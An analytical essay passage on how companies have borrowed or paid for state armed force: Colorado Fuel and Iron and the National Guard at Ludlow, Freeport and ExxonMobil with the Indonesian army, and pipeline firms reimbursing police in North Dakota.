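The badges did not persuade the strikers, who had moved into tent colonies near the mouths of the canyons leading to the mines. On 24 September someone shot and killed a marshal employed by Colorado Fuel and Iron. On 17 October guards drove the armoured car to the colony at Forbes and fired into it with the machine gun, killing one man and hitting a boy in the leg nine times. A few days later guards killed three union men in the streets of Walsenburg. By the end of the month strikers had shot at a train of steel box cars carrying mine guards and machine guns. Counts of the dead in these first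 weeks range from "at least nine" to 32, the figure in Newman's *Ludlow anniversary news*.

The operators gave a quite different account. The Committee of Coal Mine Managers' *Facts Concerning the Struggle in Colorado for Industrial Freedom* (1914) states that the strikers had made the guards necessary, that the companies chose them with the utmost care, and that no guard ever left his post to attack a striker. The attack on Forbes is hard to reconcile with these claims. So is a remark by General Chase, who commanded the state's troops and came to detest the strike's leaders. In *The Military Occupation of the Coal Strike Zone of Colorado* (1914), he wrote that guards had in some instances "unnecessarily provoked" people in the colonies, who honestly believed that they and their families were in danger.

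### Soldiers who would not escort strikebreakers

On 28 October Governor Elias Ammons sent in the National Guard, the state's part-time soldiers. He told its general, a Denver eye doctor named John Chase, to protect property, men already at work and anyone who wanted to go back. He forbade the soldiers to help bring in strikebreakers from outside. Ammons took this rule from Thomas Patterson, a former US senator and mine owner, who argued that escorting strikebreakers would put the troops on one side of the strike.

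Strikers welcomed these soldiers. At Ludlow, the largest colony, with about 1,200 people, men, women and children lined the road for half a mile while a band played. The children wore white and carried American flags. But the strikers' trust was limited. Chase had disarmed the company guards first and expected hundreds of rifles in return, yet the colony handed over only 20 or 30 weapons, one of them a child's pop-gun. On 31 October, the evening before that handover, a crowd of 500 or 600 had surrounded a hotel in Trinidad where some of the disarmed guards were waiting for a train. On 8 November strikers ambushed a car and fatally shot three mine guards and their driver. By Chase's account, he lost faith in the strikers during these days. West recorded the same killings but still called the district comparatively quiet while Ammons's rule lasted.

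The companies needed men from outside to fill the mines, so peace alone was not enough. The operators' employment figures suggest how short of workers the rule left them.

| Month | Men employed at all Colorado coal mines | Soldiers as escorts for strikebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| September 1913 | 12,346 | No troops |
| October 1913 | 7,696 | No troops until the 28th |
| November 1913 | 8,016 | Forbidden until the 28th |
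| December 1913 | 9,665 | Allowed |
| March 1914 | 10,146 | Allowed |

Employment rose by 320 in November and by 1,649 in December, after Ammons had given way. Some of the December rise must have come from winter demand for coal and from strikers who returned to work, so the figures can't show how much was due to the escorts.

### "Every possible weapon"

The US attorney general was an ally of the railroads in 1894, but the Colorado mine operators faced a governor whom *Jesse F. Welborn to Woodrow Wilson* describes as having strong union sympathies. They tried to change his mind through other people.

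On 18 November Bowers wrote to the younger Rockefeller that the operators had enlisted "all the bankers of the city", who had met "our little cowboy Governor" three or four times. The bankers offered to lend the state whatever it needed to keep the militia in the field, so that men could come from Texas, New Mexico, Kansas and farther east to work under its protection. The Chamber of Commerce and the Real Estate Exchange had joined in, and fourteen newspaper editors had met and passed resolutions demanding that Governor Ammons end the strike. Bowers doubted that any governor of Colorado had ever come under such pressure, but complained that Ammons was still talking to the union.

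On 28 November, Chase issued an order that let his troops escort strikebreakers. On 22 December, Bowers wrote that the companies had used "every possible weapon" to drive Ammons to act, and that "the big men of affairs" had helped in "whipping the agitators, including the governor". So many miners were arriving from the south and east that he expected to have all the men he could use within a week or so.

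Ammons gave the Commission a different explanation. He said he had known from the start that his rule was a stretch, and that he dropped it because the last settlement talks had failed on 27 November. The state's attorney general had also advised him that the rule had no basis in Colorado law. West suspected that the attorney general was one of Bowers's weapons, but his only evidence, which is thin, was that the attorney general took no interest in whether the soldiers' later actions were legal.

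Bowers was writing to his employer and had good reason to claim success. But his first letter can't be hindsight, because it describes the meetings and what the bankers wanted ten days before they got it. Ammons may have been sincere about the failed talks and still have been in no position to refuse the bankers, because by then he needed them to pay his troops.

### Lending the state its army

The state had no money for a long campaign. It could pay its troops with certificates of indebtedness, which promised later payment with interest, but the state auditor, Roady Kenehan, refused to issue them. He said he might be personally liable if they were improper. The operators said that Kenehan, a former union official, was simply helping the strikers. Ammons asked bankers in Denver and elsewhere to advance the money, and they did. The World Journal reports testimony that the cost was about $5,000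 a day. Kenehan held out until 1 December, when he had to approve payment in scrip, according to Hellraisers Journal's *Colorado Federation of Labor Issues Call for State Convention*.

Soldiers could not easily spend the state's certificates, so someone had to cash them. Welborn testified that Colorado Fuel and Iron had paid militiamen between $75,000 and $80,000 on such certificates. The company also housed troops in its buildings and supplied them from its stores, and accepted certificates as payment. At $5,000 a day, $80,000 would have covered the whole force for 16 days. If the daily cost had stayed the same until the main withdrawal on 17 April, the total would have been about $855,000, and the company's advances less than a tenth of it.

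Colorado Fuel and Iron was lending this money and was to collect it from the taxpayers, with interest. Firms that reimburse American police forces today pay for a service and don't expect their money back. If the state repaid the loans, the company would have had the use of troops for nothing. Its main risk was that an official like Kenehan would refuse to pay. That risk was probably worth taking, since West thought the loans put Ammons under an obligation to the state's large financial interests just as they were asking him for a favour.

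Kensington Council No. 16 of the Junior Order United American Mechanics, a Denver fraternal society, defended the Guard in its *Statement of the Strike Situation in Colorado* (1914). It blamed Kenehan for leaving soldiers without wages for three months by April. Increasingly, the men who could afford to stay in the field were those who had another employer.

### The guards enlist

Many of the original guardsmen were clerks, businessmen and college graduates, and they soon asked to go home to their jobs. Their replacements were recruited from the strike district and included men the companies had brought there as guards. At Segundo, within a week or two of the troops' arrival, strikers recognised a man in uniform who had helped to fire on the colony at Forbes. Two Guard captains, Van Cise and Garwood, testified that company guards had enlisted, and West says Chase approved the enlistments.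 Chase wrote that he had undertaken to send the disarmed guards out of the district, though both accounts may be true if they concern different men.

In uniform, these men had powers they had lacked as sheriff's deputies. In a case from a strike at Cripple Creek in 1904, the state's Supreme Court had ruled that troops sent to keep the peace could set aside civil law wherever they were, even without a declaration of martial law. Chase set up a military commission, which dealt with 172 prisoners. Some strikers spent weeks in jail without charge, one of them 53 days. Soldiers arrested Mary "Mother" Jones, a union organiser over eighty, and held her for nine weeks without visitors. After her release, they took her off a train and held her for another 26 days, then let her go just before the Supreme Court was due to consider her case.

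A committee that the state's unions appointed at Ammons's suggestion heard 163 witnesses over three weeks. It reported that mine guards were telling militiamen whom to arrest and whom to release, and asked Ammons to discharge every mine guard from the force. Four of its five members were union men, and West conceded that it may not have been impartial. But the University of Denver, in its history of the strike, similarly concludes that the Guard became "little more than a strike-breaking force", partly because of the state's shortage of money and the sympathies of the Guard's leaders.

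Chase insisted to the end that his men had taken no side. He wrote that they had come to distrust the strikers because the strikers hid rifles, lied about them and shot at working miners. His defense has some merit, since even a neutral army would have had to search the tents for guns, and the people living in them would have resented it. But it doesn't explain why men on the companies' payroll did the searching.

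By the spring the companies were paying some soldiers directly. In the week before 20 April, Guard officers and mine owners together raised a new cavalry unit of about 100 men, called Troop A. Its captain, Edwin Carson, said that no more than 30 were mine guards and that the rest were mine superintendents, pit bosses, clerks "and the like". The men lived and worked at the mines, where they were on call, and the companies were to pay them except when they were on active service. Bowers told Rockefeller on 18 April that the state would arm and drill the volunteers, that the county sheriff would command them, and that Ammons was in favour because the state would not have to pay their wages.

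Troop A was as close to a private army as borrowed state force can be. The companies supplied the men and most of their pay, and the state supplied training, rifles and the right to use them. The governor had more reason to agree to this because the state was short of money.

### Ludlow

Ammons had withdrawn most of the Guard by 17 April. He left about 35 men of Company B near Ludlow under Lieutenant Karl Linderfelt, who commanded in practice although a major outranked him. Linderfelt had first come to the district in October to find out whether troops were needed, and while there he had become a deputy and led a party of mine guards. Company B had once been made up of Denver clerks and professional men, but by April it consisted of mine guards, professional soldiers and adventurers who had chosen to stay. A board of Guard officers later wrote that the company had come to share "the hatred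 of the mine guards" for the people in the tents.

On the morning of 20 April soldiers occupied a hill near the colony, set up a machine gun and exploded two dynamite bombs. Linderfelt had made the bombs to call help from the mines, but the strikers did not know they were signals. About 60 strikers took rifles to a railway cutting, and the firing lasted all day. By evening Troop A had arrived, and soldiers were in the colony, looting the burning tents. Five men and an eleven-year-old boy died of gunshot wounds. Two women and eleven children died in a pit under one of the tents, where they had sheltered from the bullets. One soldier was killed.

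Three of the dead strikers were prisoners when soldiers shot them. One was Louis Tikas, who led the Greek miners and had spent the morning trying to prevent a fight. Linderfelt broke a rifle over his head and walked away, and others then shot Tikas three times in the back. Most of the 50 to 75 soldiers standing around the prisoners belonged to Troop A.

The two sides never agreed on who began the fighting. The Guard's board of officers accused the strikers of planning the attack. The Kensington Council reasonably argued that 34 soldiers in scattered groups were unlikely to have picked a fight with several hundred armed men, but that argument applies only to the morning, not to what the soldiers did after their reinforcements came. The Committee of Coal Mine Managers blamed the fire on an explosion inside a tent while the soldiers were some distance away. The officers said the fire had started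 by accident but admitted that their men had then spread it on purpose. The coroner's jury, whose verdict appears in Hellraisers Journal's *Coroner's Jury Blames Colorado Militia for the Ludlow Massacre*, found that militiamen or mine guards "or both" had started the fire.

Others besides the jury could not tell the company guards from the National Guard. Frank Bayes, who lived on a ranch nearby, had sheltered women and children from the colony. When he returned two days later, he found his furniture smashed, his water tank drained and a note that called this his pay "for harboring the Union". It was signed "B. F. and C. N. G.", which Bayes took to mean Baldwin-Felts and the Colorado National Guard.

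### The same strikers and another army

The Colorado strikers faced state soldiers twice and federal soldiers once within seven months, a rough test of how much legitimacy matters. In October 1913 they greeted the Guard with a band. After Ludlow, union leaders called on workers throughout the state to form armed companies, and between 700 and 1,000 strikers took over an 18-mile strip of country. They burned mine buildings and surrounded the soldiers at Ludlow. About 200 strikers killed nine mine guards and strikebreakers at Forbes, where guards had fired on the tents in October. Chase had 650 men in the field by the end of the week, but they did not try to push south towards Trinidad, where the union was keeping order and handing out rifles. More than 50 people died in ten days, according to Andrews, in *The Colorado Coalfield War of 1913-'14*.

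Every newspaper in Denver condemned the Guard, though five months earlier many of the state's editors had pressed Ammons on the companies' behalf. Patterson told the Chamber of Commerce he believed nine out of ten women in the city thought Ludlow was a deliberate slaughter.

Federal troops arrived around 30 April and the fighting stopped. A writer in *The Colorado Mine War* (1914) credited cavalry who were ready to open fire on anyone who disturbed the peace. But strikers had attacked the Guard even though it was also ready to open fire, with machine guns. The operators complained that union leaders had told their men never to attack United States soldiers. They wrote that there would have been no serious violence if the union had treated the state's troops the same way.

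This is better evidence against them than against the union they meant to reproach. The federal soldiers did not work for the mines, and their orders, much like the ones Ammons had withdrawn in November, kept them from helping to bring in strikebreakers. Fear of a much larger army and exhaustion after ten days of fighting must also have mattered, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of legitimacy. It does suggest that strikers were judging whom the soldiers served and were quicker to fight once they recognised the guards.

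The companies still won. By 1 August, Rockefeller wrote that nearly all the mines were running, at 70 or 80% of normal output, and that only the federal troops were keeping the remaining tent colonies in check. The union called off the strike on 10 December without winning recognition. After the companies' use of the Guard had discredited it, the federal government stepped in at public expense, and its neutral soldiers protected working mines more effectively than the partisan Guard had.

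### What Ludlow cost the men behind it

Hardly anyone in uniform was punished for the killings. The Guard court-martialled ten officers and twelve enlisted men and, according to the University of Denver's history, exonerated them all. But West says the court found Linderfelt guilty of hitting Tikas and demoted him slightly. The authorities arrested 408 miners and indicted 332 of them for murder, although the courts eventually threw out every case. Mine guards who enlisted had therefore gained protection from punishment as well as the power to arrest.

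After Ludlow, mourners in black paraded outside Rockefeller's New York office, and cartoonists attacked him and his father. The previous October he had written to Bowers that "we will stand by you to the end", and Bowers had shown the letters to other mine owners. Now both men tried to distance themselves from the conflict. Bowers wrote on 25 April that the company had received "altogether too prominent a place in this trouble", and Rockefeller telegraphed the next day to ask how many other companies were involved. They could not keep that distance once the Commission had the letters.

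He first tried publicity, hiring Ivy Lee, the press agent of the Pennsylvania Railroad, and secretly paying for bulletins that went out under the operators' name. One bulletin listed a year's pay for union officials as if they had earned it in nine weeks, and the operators did not correct it until the Commission exposed the error that December. The managers' account of the strike came out in the same campaign, which is a reason to read it with care.

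Rockefeller also began to change how the company dealt with its workers. In August 1914 he asked Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to outline a system in which miners could take complaints to a joint board. Bowers and Welborn objected that adopting it during the strike would look like admitting the union had been right, and Rockefeller agreed to wait. When the companies rejected President Woodrow Wilson's peace plan in September, the criticism grew. Starr Murphy, Rockefeller's lawyer, warned Welborn in October that public opinion was hostile and "has got to be reckoned with".

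In January 1915, with the strike over, Colorado Fuel and Iron invited its miners to elect one representative for every 250 men to meet its executives in Denver. Superintendents had to stay away from the elections. West called the plan a "hypocritical pretense" of collective bargaining, meant to quiet Rockefeller's critics. The letters support his account of the motive. The miners could now reach executives without going through their superintendents, which the company had refused to allow before Ludlow, but the union had no part in the plan.

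## ExxonMobil, Freeport and the Indonesian army

Two American companies supported Indonesia's national army for decades in provinces where it was fighting separatist rebels. Colorado's mine companies, by comparison, lent a governor money to keep part-time soldiers in the field for a few months. Freeport-McMoRan runs the Grasberg copper and gold mine in the mountains of Papua, at the eastern end of Indonesia, and ExxonMobil ran the Arun gas field in Aceh, at the western end, until 2015. Both companies borrowed force by contracting for it, though the public learned much of what they had paid for only through shareholders, journalists and a lawsuit.

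The army wanted the companies' money because the state did not fully fund it. Under President Soeharto, who ruled from 1966 to 1998, the army covered most of its costs with income from its own businesses, some of them criminal. Human Rights Watch, in *Too High a Price*, found that money from outside the budget was supposed to support the troops but often enriched individuals, and that nobody monitored it. A company that paid for soldiers' meals therefore could not easily tell whether the soldiers got them.

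### What Freeport paid for

Troops have guarded Freeport's mine since the early 1970s, and a company spokesman said in 2003 that Freeport had been paying them since that decade. The payments became regular after riots in the nearby town of Timika in March 1996. Global Witness, a London-based group that investigates the money behind natural resources, examined the payments in *Paying for Protection* (2005). The report cites Lesley McCulloch, an academic who relied on unnamed Freeport employees and wrote that the military had demanded $100m after the riots, then settled for $35m for a new base and $11m a year.

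Freeport confirmed that it had spent $35m on housing and offices for soldiers and police. The yearly payments it disclosed, including $5.6m in 2002 and $5.9m in 2003, were well below McCulloch's figure. It first published such figures in early 2003, after two New York City pension funds that owned its shares asked about its dealings with the army. The table compares four other years' payments with Freeport's spending on its own security department, whose guards are unarmed.

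| Year | Support for army and police ($m) | Own security department ($m) | Army and police share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 41% |
| 2004 | 6.9 | 12.3 | 36% |
| 2024 | 26 | 63 | 29% |
| 2025 | 23 | 59 | 28% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures include overheads, and at least some of the earlier ones cover only the local subsidiary's share of the cost, so the growth between them is approximate. The recent figures come from Freeport-McMoRan's 2025 and 2026 reports, both titled *Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*.

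In 2025, 68% of Freeport's support came in kind, as food, housing, fuel, travel and vehicle repairs. Food was the largest item. The rest was money for police and army units, including their aid programmes in local communities, and a monthly allowance for each soldier and policeman, which Freeport pays to the central government in Jakarta. Police units received 56% of the total. Freeport says it supplies no munitions.

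About 1,600 soldiers and police guarded the mine and its surroundings that year, costing Freeport about $14,400 each. The company's roughly 1,140 unarmed guards, contractors and drivers cost it about $51,800 each. The soldiers and police thus cost Freeport little more than a quarter as much per person, presumably mainly because the government employed them.

The payments are small relative to the mine's output. Freeport sold 1.2 billion pounds of Indonesian copper in 2025, according to Freeport-McMoRan's *2025 Annual Report*, so the $23m in support for the army and police comes to just under two cents a pound. At a copper price of $4 a pound, that would be about half of 1% of the copper revenue, before counting 1.1 million ounces of gold.

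Freeport therefore spends most of its security budget on its own people, but relies entirely on state forces for armed protection. In February 2025, for example, company security staff found that someone was robbing an industrial park near the mine and called the police. The police fired warning shots, then shot and arrested a man with a machete, and a court later sent him to prison.

### The general's food money

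Some of the early money appears to have gone to officers personally. Global Witness found that between May 2001 and March 2003 Freeport's subsidiary had apparently paid $247,705 to Major-General Mahidin Simbolon, who commanded the army in Papua. All but two small payments seem to have gone to him rather than the army. Freeport described $47,568 as being for an army hospital, $10,000 as being for an anniversary party, and most of a series of monthly payments as being for food. Those payments totalled $57,800 over 22 months, or about $2,600 a month. A major-general's basic pay in 2000 was about $200 a month.

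Dozens of other officers appear to have received money too, usually between $200 and $3,000 at a time. Ordinary soldiers got much less. Simbolon and the army's chief of staff told reporters in 2003 that each man at the mine received 125,000 rupiah a month, then worth about $13. For the 2,300 soldiers and police there, that comes to about $360,000 a year, or 6% of what Freeport paid in 2003. Food and housing may explain much of the rest, but Freeport would not tell Global Witness how it checked where the money went.

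The *Jakarta Post* remarked that soldiers around the mine "may as well call themselves the Freeport Army". Some of Freeport's money apparently also went to the army's regional headquarters in Jayapura, nearly 500 kilometres away, which directed operations against the Papuan independence movement. If so, Freeport was helping to finance one side in a war as well as the guards on its road.

Freeport denied paying officers directly. Its spokesman told Brummitt (2005), of the Associated Press, that it supported transport and logistics, and Simbolon told Global Witness he knew of no direct payments. That December, The New York Times' *Below a Mountain of Wealth, a River of Waste* (2005) described the company's financial support for the military and, according to Global Witness's *Freeport payments Indonesian military draw official scrutiny*, concluded that some of the money went directly to officers.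 Simbolon then changed his account. *General confirms Freeport payments* (Siboro and Hotland, 2005) reported that he confirmed Freeport had directly paid soldiers and police who guarded the mine, and that he said the money covered meals, transport, clothing and medicine. Freeport-McMoRan (2005) replied to the Times that it had been open about its support and had given it at the government's request.

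Freeport apparently stopped paying individual officers after April 2003, within weeks of its first disclosure to American regulators. The company would not say whether a review had prompted the change, but the timing suggests that the payments ended because of publicity rather than its own controls.

Freeport had also spent heavily on people close to Soeharto. Between 1991 and 1997 it guaranteed $673m in loans so that his allies could buy shares in the mine and some of its support services. It provided at least another $61.6m in financing that it later had to write off, more than two and a half times the $23.1m it disclosed for soldiers and police in 2001–04. The company argued it had little choice because these people dominated the economy. Indonesian prosecutors questioned Freeport's chief executive for nine hours in 1998 but brought no charges.

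### Guards the company could not send home

Global Witness asked Freeport whether the law required the payments. Freeport replied that it made them at the government's request and that there was "no alternative" to relying on the army and police. Rio Tinto, its partner in the mine, said it believed the payments were legally required, but would not name the law. General Endriartono Sutarto, who commanded the armed forces, reportedly told journalists in 2003, "We don't compel Freeport to do that."

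The three answers are easier to reconcile if one separates who controlled the soldiers from who paid for them. Indonesia has designated the mine a "national vital object", which gives the police and army a legal role in guarding it. The government decides whom to send and what they do. It had its own reasons to guard the mine, which paid it $2.35bn in taxes and royalties between 1992 and 2003. Freeport could perhaps have stopped paying for the soldiers, but they would have stayed, and they would have been short of food.

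Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, a former international judge who advised Freeport on human rights, argued that soldiers who live in poor conditions are more likely to abuse people nearby. If so, the company has to look after the soldiers who guard it partly to protect local people from them. In 2004 the New York City pension funds proposed that Freeport suspend its payments until Indonesia cooperated fully with a murder investigation. Richard Adkerson, the chief executive, told shareholders that this would undermine the company's relationship with the government and the security of its operations. The proposal failed.

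The funds had begun asking questions because of the murders. On 31 August 2002, gunmen ambushed a group of Freeport teachers close to two army posts, killing two Americans and an Indonesian and wounding 11 other people. A draft Indonesian police report found a "strong possibility" that soldiers had carried out the attack. An unnamed intelligence analyst told the *New York Times* that the motive was extortion, and in March 2003 a State Department official told the Senate that most of the evidence appeared to point to elements of the army.

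The case against the army then weakened. The key police informer retracted his testimony, and a joint police and military inquiry found nothing to support it. In 2004 an American grand jury indicted Anthonius Wamang, a Papuan who described himself as a rebel. By May 2005 the State Department's second-in-command said the investigation did not point towards the army. But Wamang had admitted doing business with soldiers and spending the proceeds on ammunition, so his part in the attack doesn't settle whether soldiers helped him.

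Some observers similarly suspected that the army had stirred up the 1996 riots to show Freeport that it needed protection. Nobody has proved either claim. Still, a company is in a weak position to bargain with its guards when it can't rule out that they are behind an attack. Freeport resembled the customers of Tilly's racketeers, except that Papua also had real rebels, and Freeport could not tell how much of the danger came from them and how much from the army.

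The soldiers' presence can also make the company a target. Wamang said he had mistaken the teachers for soldiers, who often travelled in Freeport vehicles. In 1977, after rebels cut the pipeline that carried the mine's copper, the army retaliated by destroying most of the 17 buildings that Freeport had put up for local people. The company had built them to calm protests over its land.

Freeport renewed its agreements with the national police and the army in 2025. It reported no shootings connected with its operations between January 2021 and the end of 2025, but three followed in just over two months. On 8 January 2026 soldiers guarding a construction site exchanged fire with armed men, and no company workers were hurt. On 11 February gunmen attacked two armoured vehicles on the mine road, killing a soldier and fatally wounding a contractor. On 11 March gunmen killed an employee inside the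 mine's operating area. A separatist group claimed the February and March attacks. In late April the army announced that the group's leader had died in an operation nearby.

### Doe v. Exxon Mobil

ExxonMobil's arrangement in Aceh tied the company even more closely to the state. Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, found the Arun gas field in 1971, and its subsidiary ran the field as a contractor for Pertamina, Indonesia's state-owned oil company. The soldiers were therefore guarding a business in which their own government had a direct interest. The field stayed profitable during a civil war, earning $295m in 1998.

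The villagers who sued alleged that ExxonMobil had contracted with the army for soldiers to guard this site. A company spokesperson acknowledged in December 2005 that ExxonMobil paid for security. In *Doe v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said both parties to the lawsuit accepted that the Indonesian army had executed villagers to deter support for the rebels, routinely tortured people and punished whole villages for rebel attacks. The rebels also committed abuses.

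Eleven villagers sued ExxonMobil in Washington in 2001, anonymously because they feared reprisals. They said that soldiers who guarded the gas field had tortured, sexually assaulted or killed them or their relatives, often on suspicion of supporting the rebels. 100Reporters' *Exxon human rights case survives claim that execs knew all along* (2015) gives several of the accounts. One man said soldiers shot him in the wrist, set off a grenade beside him and left him for dead. Another said soldiers gave him electric shocks, showed him a pit of human heads and threatened to execute him. A woman said soldiers sexually assaulted her while she was pregnant.

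The case took 22 years, mostly because judges repeatedly disagreed about whether it belonged in an American court. In 2008 Judge Louis Oberdorfer refused to rule for ExxonMobil without a trial (*John Doe I, et al. v. Exxon Mobil Corporation, et al*). In 2009 Judge Royce Lamberth dismissed the case at the company's request (*John Doe VIII v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*). In 2011 an appeals court held that corporations could be liable under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in federal courts over some breaches of international law. That ruling did not stand, according to Midpage's legal database entry, *Doe v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

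In 2013 the Supreme Court made such suits harder by holding, in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, that the Alien Tort Statute presumptively did not cover conduct abroad. Lamberth let the villagers rewrite their complaint and in July 2015 allowed it to proceed. In June 2019 he dismissed the claims under the statute in *JOHN DOE I, et al v. EXXON MOBIL CORP, et al*. The company's lawyers at Paul, Weiss called this a decisive victory in *ExxonMobil Wins Dismissal of ATS Claims in Nationally Significant Decision* (2019), but the villagers still had claims under Indonesian law for ordinary wrongs such as assault and negligence.

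In 2020 the villagers' lawyers questioned Mark Snell, ExxonMobil's top lawyer for Asia and the Pacific. He refused to answer questions and was evasive about whether he was reading from notes. A judge ordered the company to pay nearly $290,000 for his conduct, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US judge orders ExxonMobil to pay nearly 290000 to plaintiffs lawyer*.

### Answering for someone else's soldiers

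The surviving claims let the villagers seek damages from the company on two grounds. One was that it had been careless in hiring, retaining or supervising the soldiers. The other was that it was vicariously liable, meaning responsible for the soldiers' wrongs much as an employer is for an employee's.

ExxonMobil's defence rested on the claim that the soldiers belonged to the Indonesian army and that the company did not control them. It argued in 2022 that too little evidence linked the soldiers who had done wrong to the company or its activities, so nobody could show that it had caused the harm. It added that even if a court could hold the Indonesian subsidiary liable, the US parent company was too far removed. It also raised objections about time limits, proof of financial loss and its right to question witnesses.

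Lamberth ruled on 22 July 2022 that a handful of claims were filed too late. With limited exceptions, he called the company's other arguments "entirely meritless". In his view, eyewitness testimony and ExxonMobil's own documents could persuade a reasonable jury that its guards had abused the villagers, according to the villagers' lawyers (Cohen Milstein, 2022) and Al Jazeera (*ExxonMobil Bid to End Indonesia Lawsuit Found ‘Meritless’*, 2022). The evidence of what the company knew was also strong. Its files contained State Department reports on the army's conduct, and its executives had received a risk assessment that described recent killings and torture by soldiers in Aceh.

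But the ruling only allowed the villagers a trial. ExxonMobil settled on 15 May 2023, nine days before the trial was due to begin. The BBC, in *ExxonMobil Settles Decades-Old Torture Case with Indonesian Villagers* (2023), described the financial terms as confidential. ExxonMobil condemned the abuses "asserted in this case against the Indonesian Military" and pointed out, in a statement The Jakarta Post (2023) carried, that nobody had accused an employee of directly harming the villagers. The case is closed, so no jury will decide whether the company was legally responsible for the soldiers' actions.

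The settlement terms are secret, so the cost to ExxonMobil is not public, but the delay must have reduced it. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar paid after 22 years is worth 34 cents at the start. There were also few claimants. The conflict killed or injured thousands of civilians, though by no means all near the gas field, and 11 plaintiffs reached the end of this case. A manager weighing the risk in 1999 would probably have considered a lawsuit a remote risk, and would have seemed right for most of the next two decades.

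Freeport's agreements with the police and army now state that the company has no command or control over them. This wording would help Freeport in a case like the villagers', but the lack of control is also a weakness, because a company that cannot command soldiers cannot dismiss the violent ones. If Freeport used its own armed guards, a court would more readily blame it for their acts, but the company could choose, train and sack them.

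### The Voluntary Principles

Mining and oil companies have tried to regain some influence over their guards through the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights. The American State Department and the British Foreign Office drew these up in 2000 with companies and human rights organisations, and Freeport was a founding member. No law requires companies to join, but those that do commit to assessing the risk that guards will abuse people and to handling their dealings with public forces and private guards accordingly. They also report each year on what they have done.

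Freeport attaches the Principles to its agreements with the army and police, and says it trained about 1,500 of their personnel in human rights before deployment in 2025. If somebody accuses a soldier of abuse, a company officer records the complaint and passes it to the relevant government institution, which may be the army itself. The company can then urge that institution to act.

The payments have changed since the early 2000s. Most of the support is now in kind, and Freeport publishes far more about it. But the Principles probably explain only part of the change, since Freeport had already endorsed them when the apparent payments to General Simbolon began.

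There is much less evidence that soldiers and police now hurt fewer people, and most of it comes from Freeport. Freeport-McMoRan acknowledged in its report for 2011, more than a decade after it joined, that a confrontation between strikers and police that year left one person dead and several injured. Shootings on or near the mine road killed nine more people in 2011, though the company did not know who had fired.

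Freeport reported that nobody made a security complaint through its own channels in 2024 or 2025. The guards may have behaved well, or gold panners may have thought it unwise to complain to the company about the police. About 5,900 unlicensed panners and relatives were living near the operations in 2025, and panners have clashed with police who tried to move them. Freeport also says it knows of continuing allegations of abuse by government forces in the region.

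A 2025 assessment found no harm to human rights by security staff, but it covered Freeport's smelter and refinery in Java, not the mine in Papua, and its finding concerned the company's employees and contractors. An accounting firm visited the mine in June that year, but its task was to evaluate how Freeport manages security and human rights risks.

Soldiers and police who are not assigned to protect Freeport's mine may also stay within its area of roughly 2,900 square kilometres. Freeport reports that none of them received its human rights training in 2024 or 2025.

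## Pipeline companies and reimbursed police in Minnesota and North Dakota

Freeport helped feed soldiers whom the Indonesian state had not fully paid for. American states can afford their own police, but two oil pipeline companies covered much of the cost of policing protests against their pipelines. Energy Transfer built the Dakota Access pipeline through North Dakota in 2016–17, and the Canadian company Enbridge laid its new Line 3 across northern Minnesota in 2020–21. Energy Transfer hired armed contractors during the protests and gave the state money afterwards. Minnesota's regulators, who had seen policing costs rise in North Dakota, made Enbridge agree before construction began that it would reimburse the police.

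### TigerSwan's missing licence

Members of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe led the protests against Dakota Access, and thousands of people joined them. In September 2016 Energy Transfer hired TigerSwan, a security company from North Carolina, to guard the construction, according to the High Plains Reader's *ND Board files civil action against TigerSwan*. In June 2017 North Dakota's Private Investigation and Security Board, which licenses private guards and detectives, sued TigerSwan and its founder, James Reese, for working without a licence.

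The board alleged that TigerSwan's employees had guarded workers and equipment with semi-automatic rifles and handguns and had gathered intelligence on protesters, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. Some of the employees were still armed and in North Dakota when the board sued. Unlicensed security work is a misdemeanor there, but local prosecutors had filed no charges, according to The Intercept's *TigerSwan Faces Lawsuit Over Unlicensed Security Operations in North Dakota* (2017).

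TigerSwan withdrew its staff soon afterwards. A judge dismissed the suit, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in August 2019 but would not make the board pay TigerSwan's legal costs (Associated Press, 2019). The board had meanwhile opened a separate administrative case seeking fines of up to $2m (Associated Press, 2018). TigerSwan offered to pay fines if it did not have to admit wrongdoing, and in 2020 it reportedly settled for $175,000.

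Even the full $2m would have been only about a twentieth of 1% of the pipeline's cost of roughly $3.8bn, and the board sought it from TigerSwan, not Energy Transfer. That is a very small sanction for putting men with rifles into a well-policed state, probably because TigerSwan mostly did the everyday work of licensed guards, standing beside machinery and watching people. Energy Transfer left the arrests to the police. A firm in a strong state can apparently add hired guards to borrowed police at little legal risk, as long as the guards don't try to do the police's job.

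### The bill for policing Dakota Access

Police made 761 arrests between August 2016 and February 2017. Public agencies spent $38m on policing the protests, according to Grist, an environmental news site. That is about $50,000 per arrest, though much of the money presumably went on keeping officers in a remote area for months.

In September 2017, after oil had begun flowing, Energy Transfer gave North Dakota $15m, or 39% of the cost of policing the pipeline protests. Unlike the bankers' loans for the Colorado Guard, the money came after the police had finished their work, so it could influence them less, unless officials had expected it.

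North Dakota also sued the federal government in 2019, arguing that the Army Corps of Engineers had let the protests grow by allowing protesters to camp on land it managed. Greenberg Traurig (2026), the state's law firm, lists the claims as negligence, gross negligence, civil trespass and public nuisance. Judge Dan Traynor ruled for the state in 2025 and awarded it about $27.8m. In his view, the Corps had avoided its duty to require a permit that would have restricted what the protesters could do.

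The federal government appealed, then agreed in June 2026 to pay the whole amount, according to Steurer's *Federal government to pay North Dakota $28M for Dakota Access pipeline protests*. The Justice Department said it still disputed Traynor's legal analysis, but acknowledged "in hindsight" that the government under President Barack Obama could have done more to reduce the effects on North Dakotans.

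In this case a government paid damages for doing too little about protesters, whereas ExxonMobil had faced damages over what soldiers did to villagers near its gas field. Because the case settled, no appeal court endorsed Traynor's reasoning. But the $27.8m in damages gives officials who manage federal land a reason to clear the next camp early, which would benefit a pipeline company without it having to pay or ask anyone.

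The settlement brought North Dakota's total recovery to $37.8m, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *North Dakota Secures $27.8 Million DAPL Protest Settlement*. The other $10m was an earlier Justice Department grant. Federal taxpayers have therefore paid almost all of the $38m that the policing cost. With Energy Transfer's $15m, the state seems to have taken in about $52.8m, before subtracting any interest on what it had borrowed.

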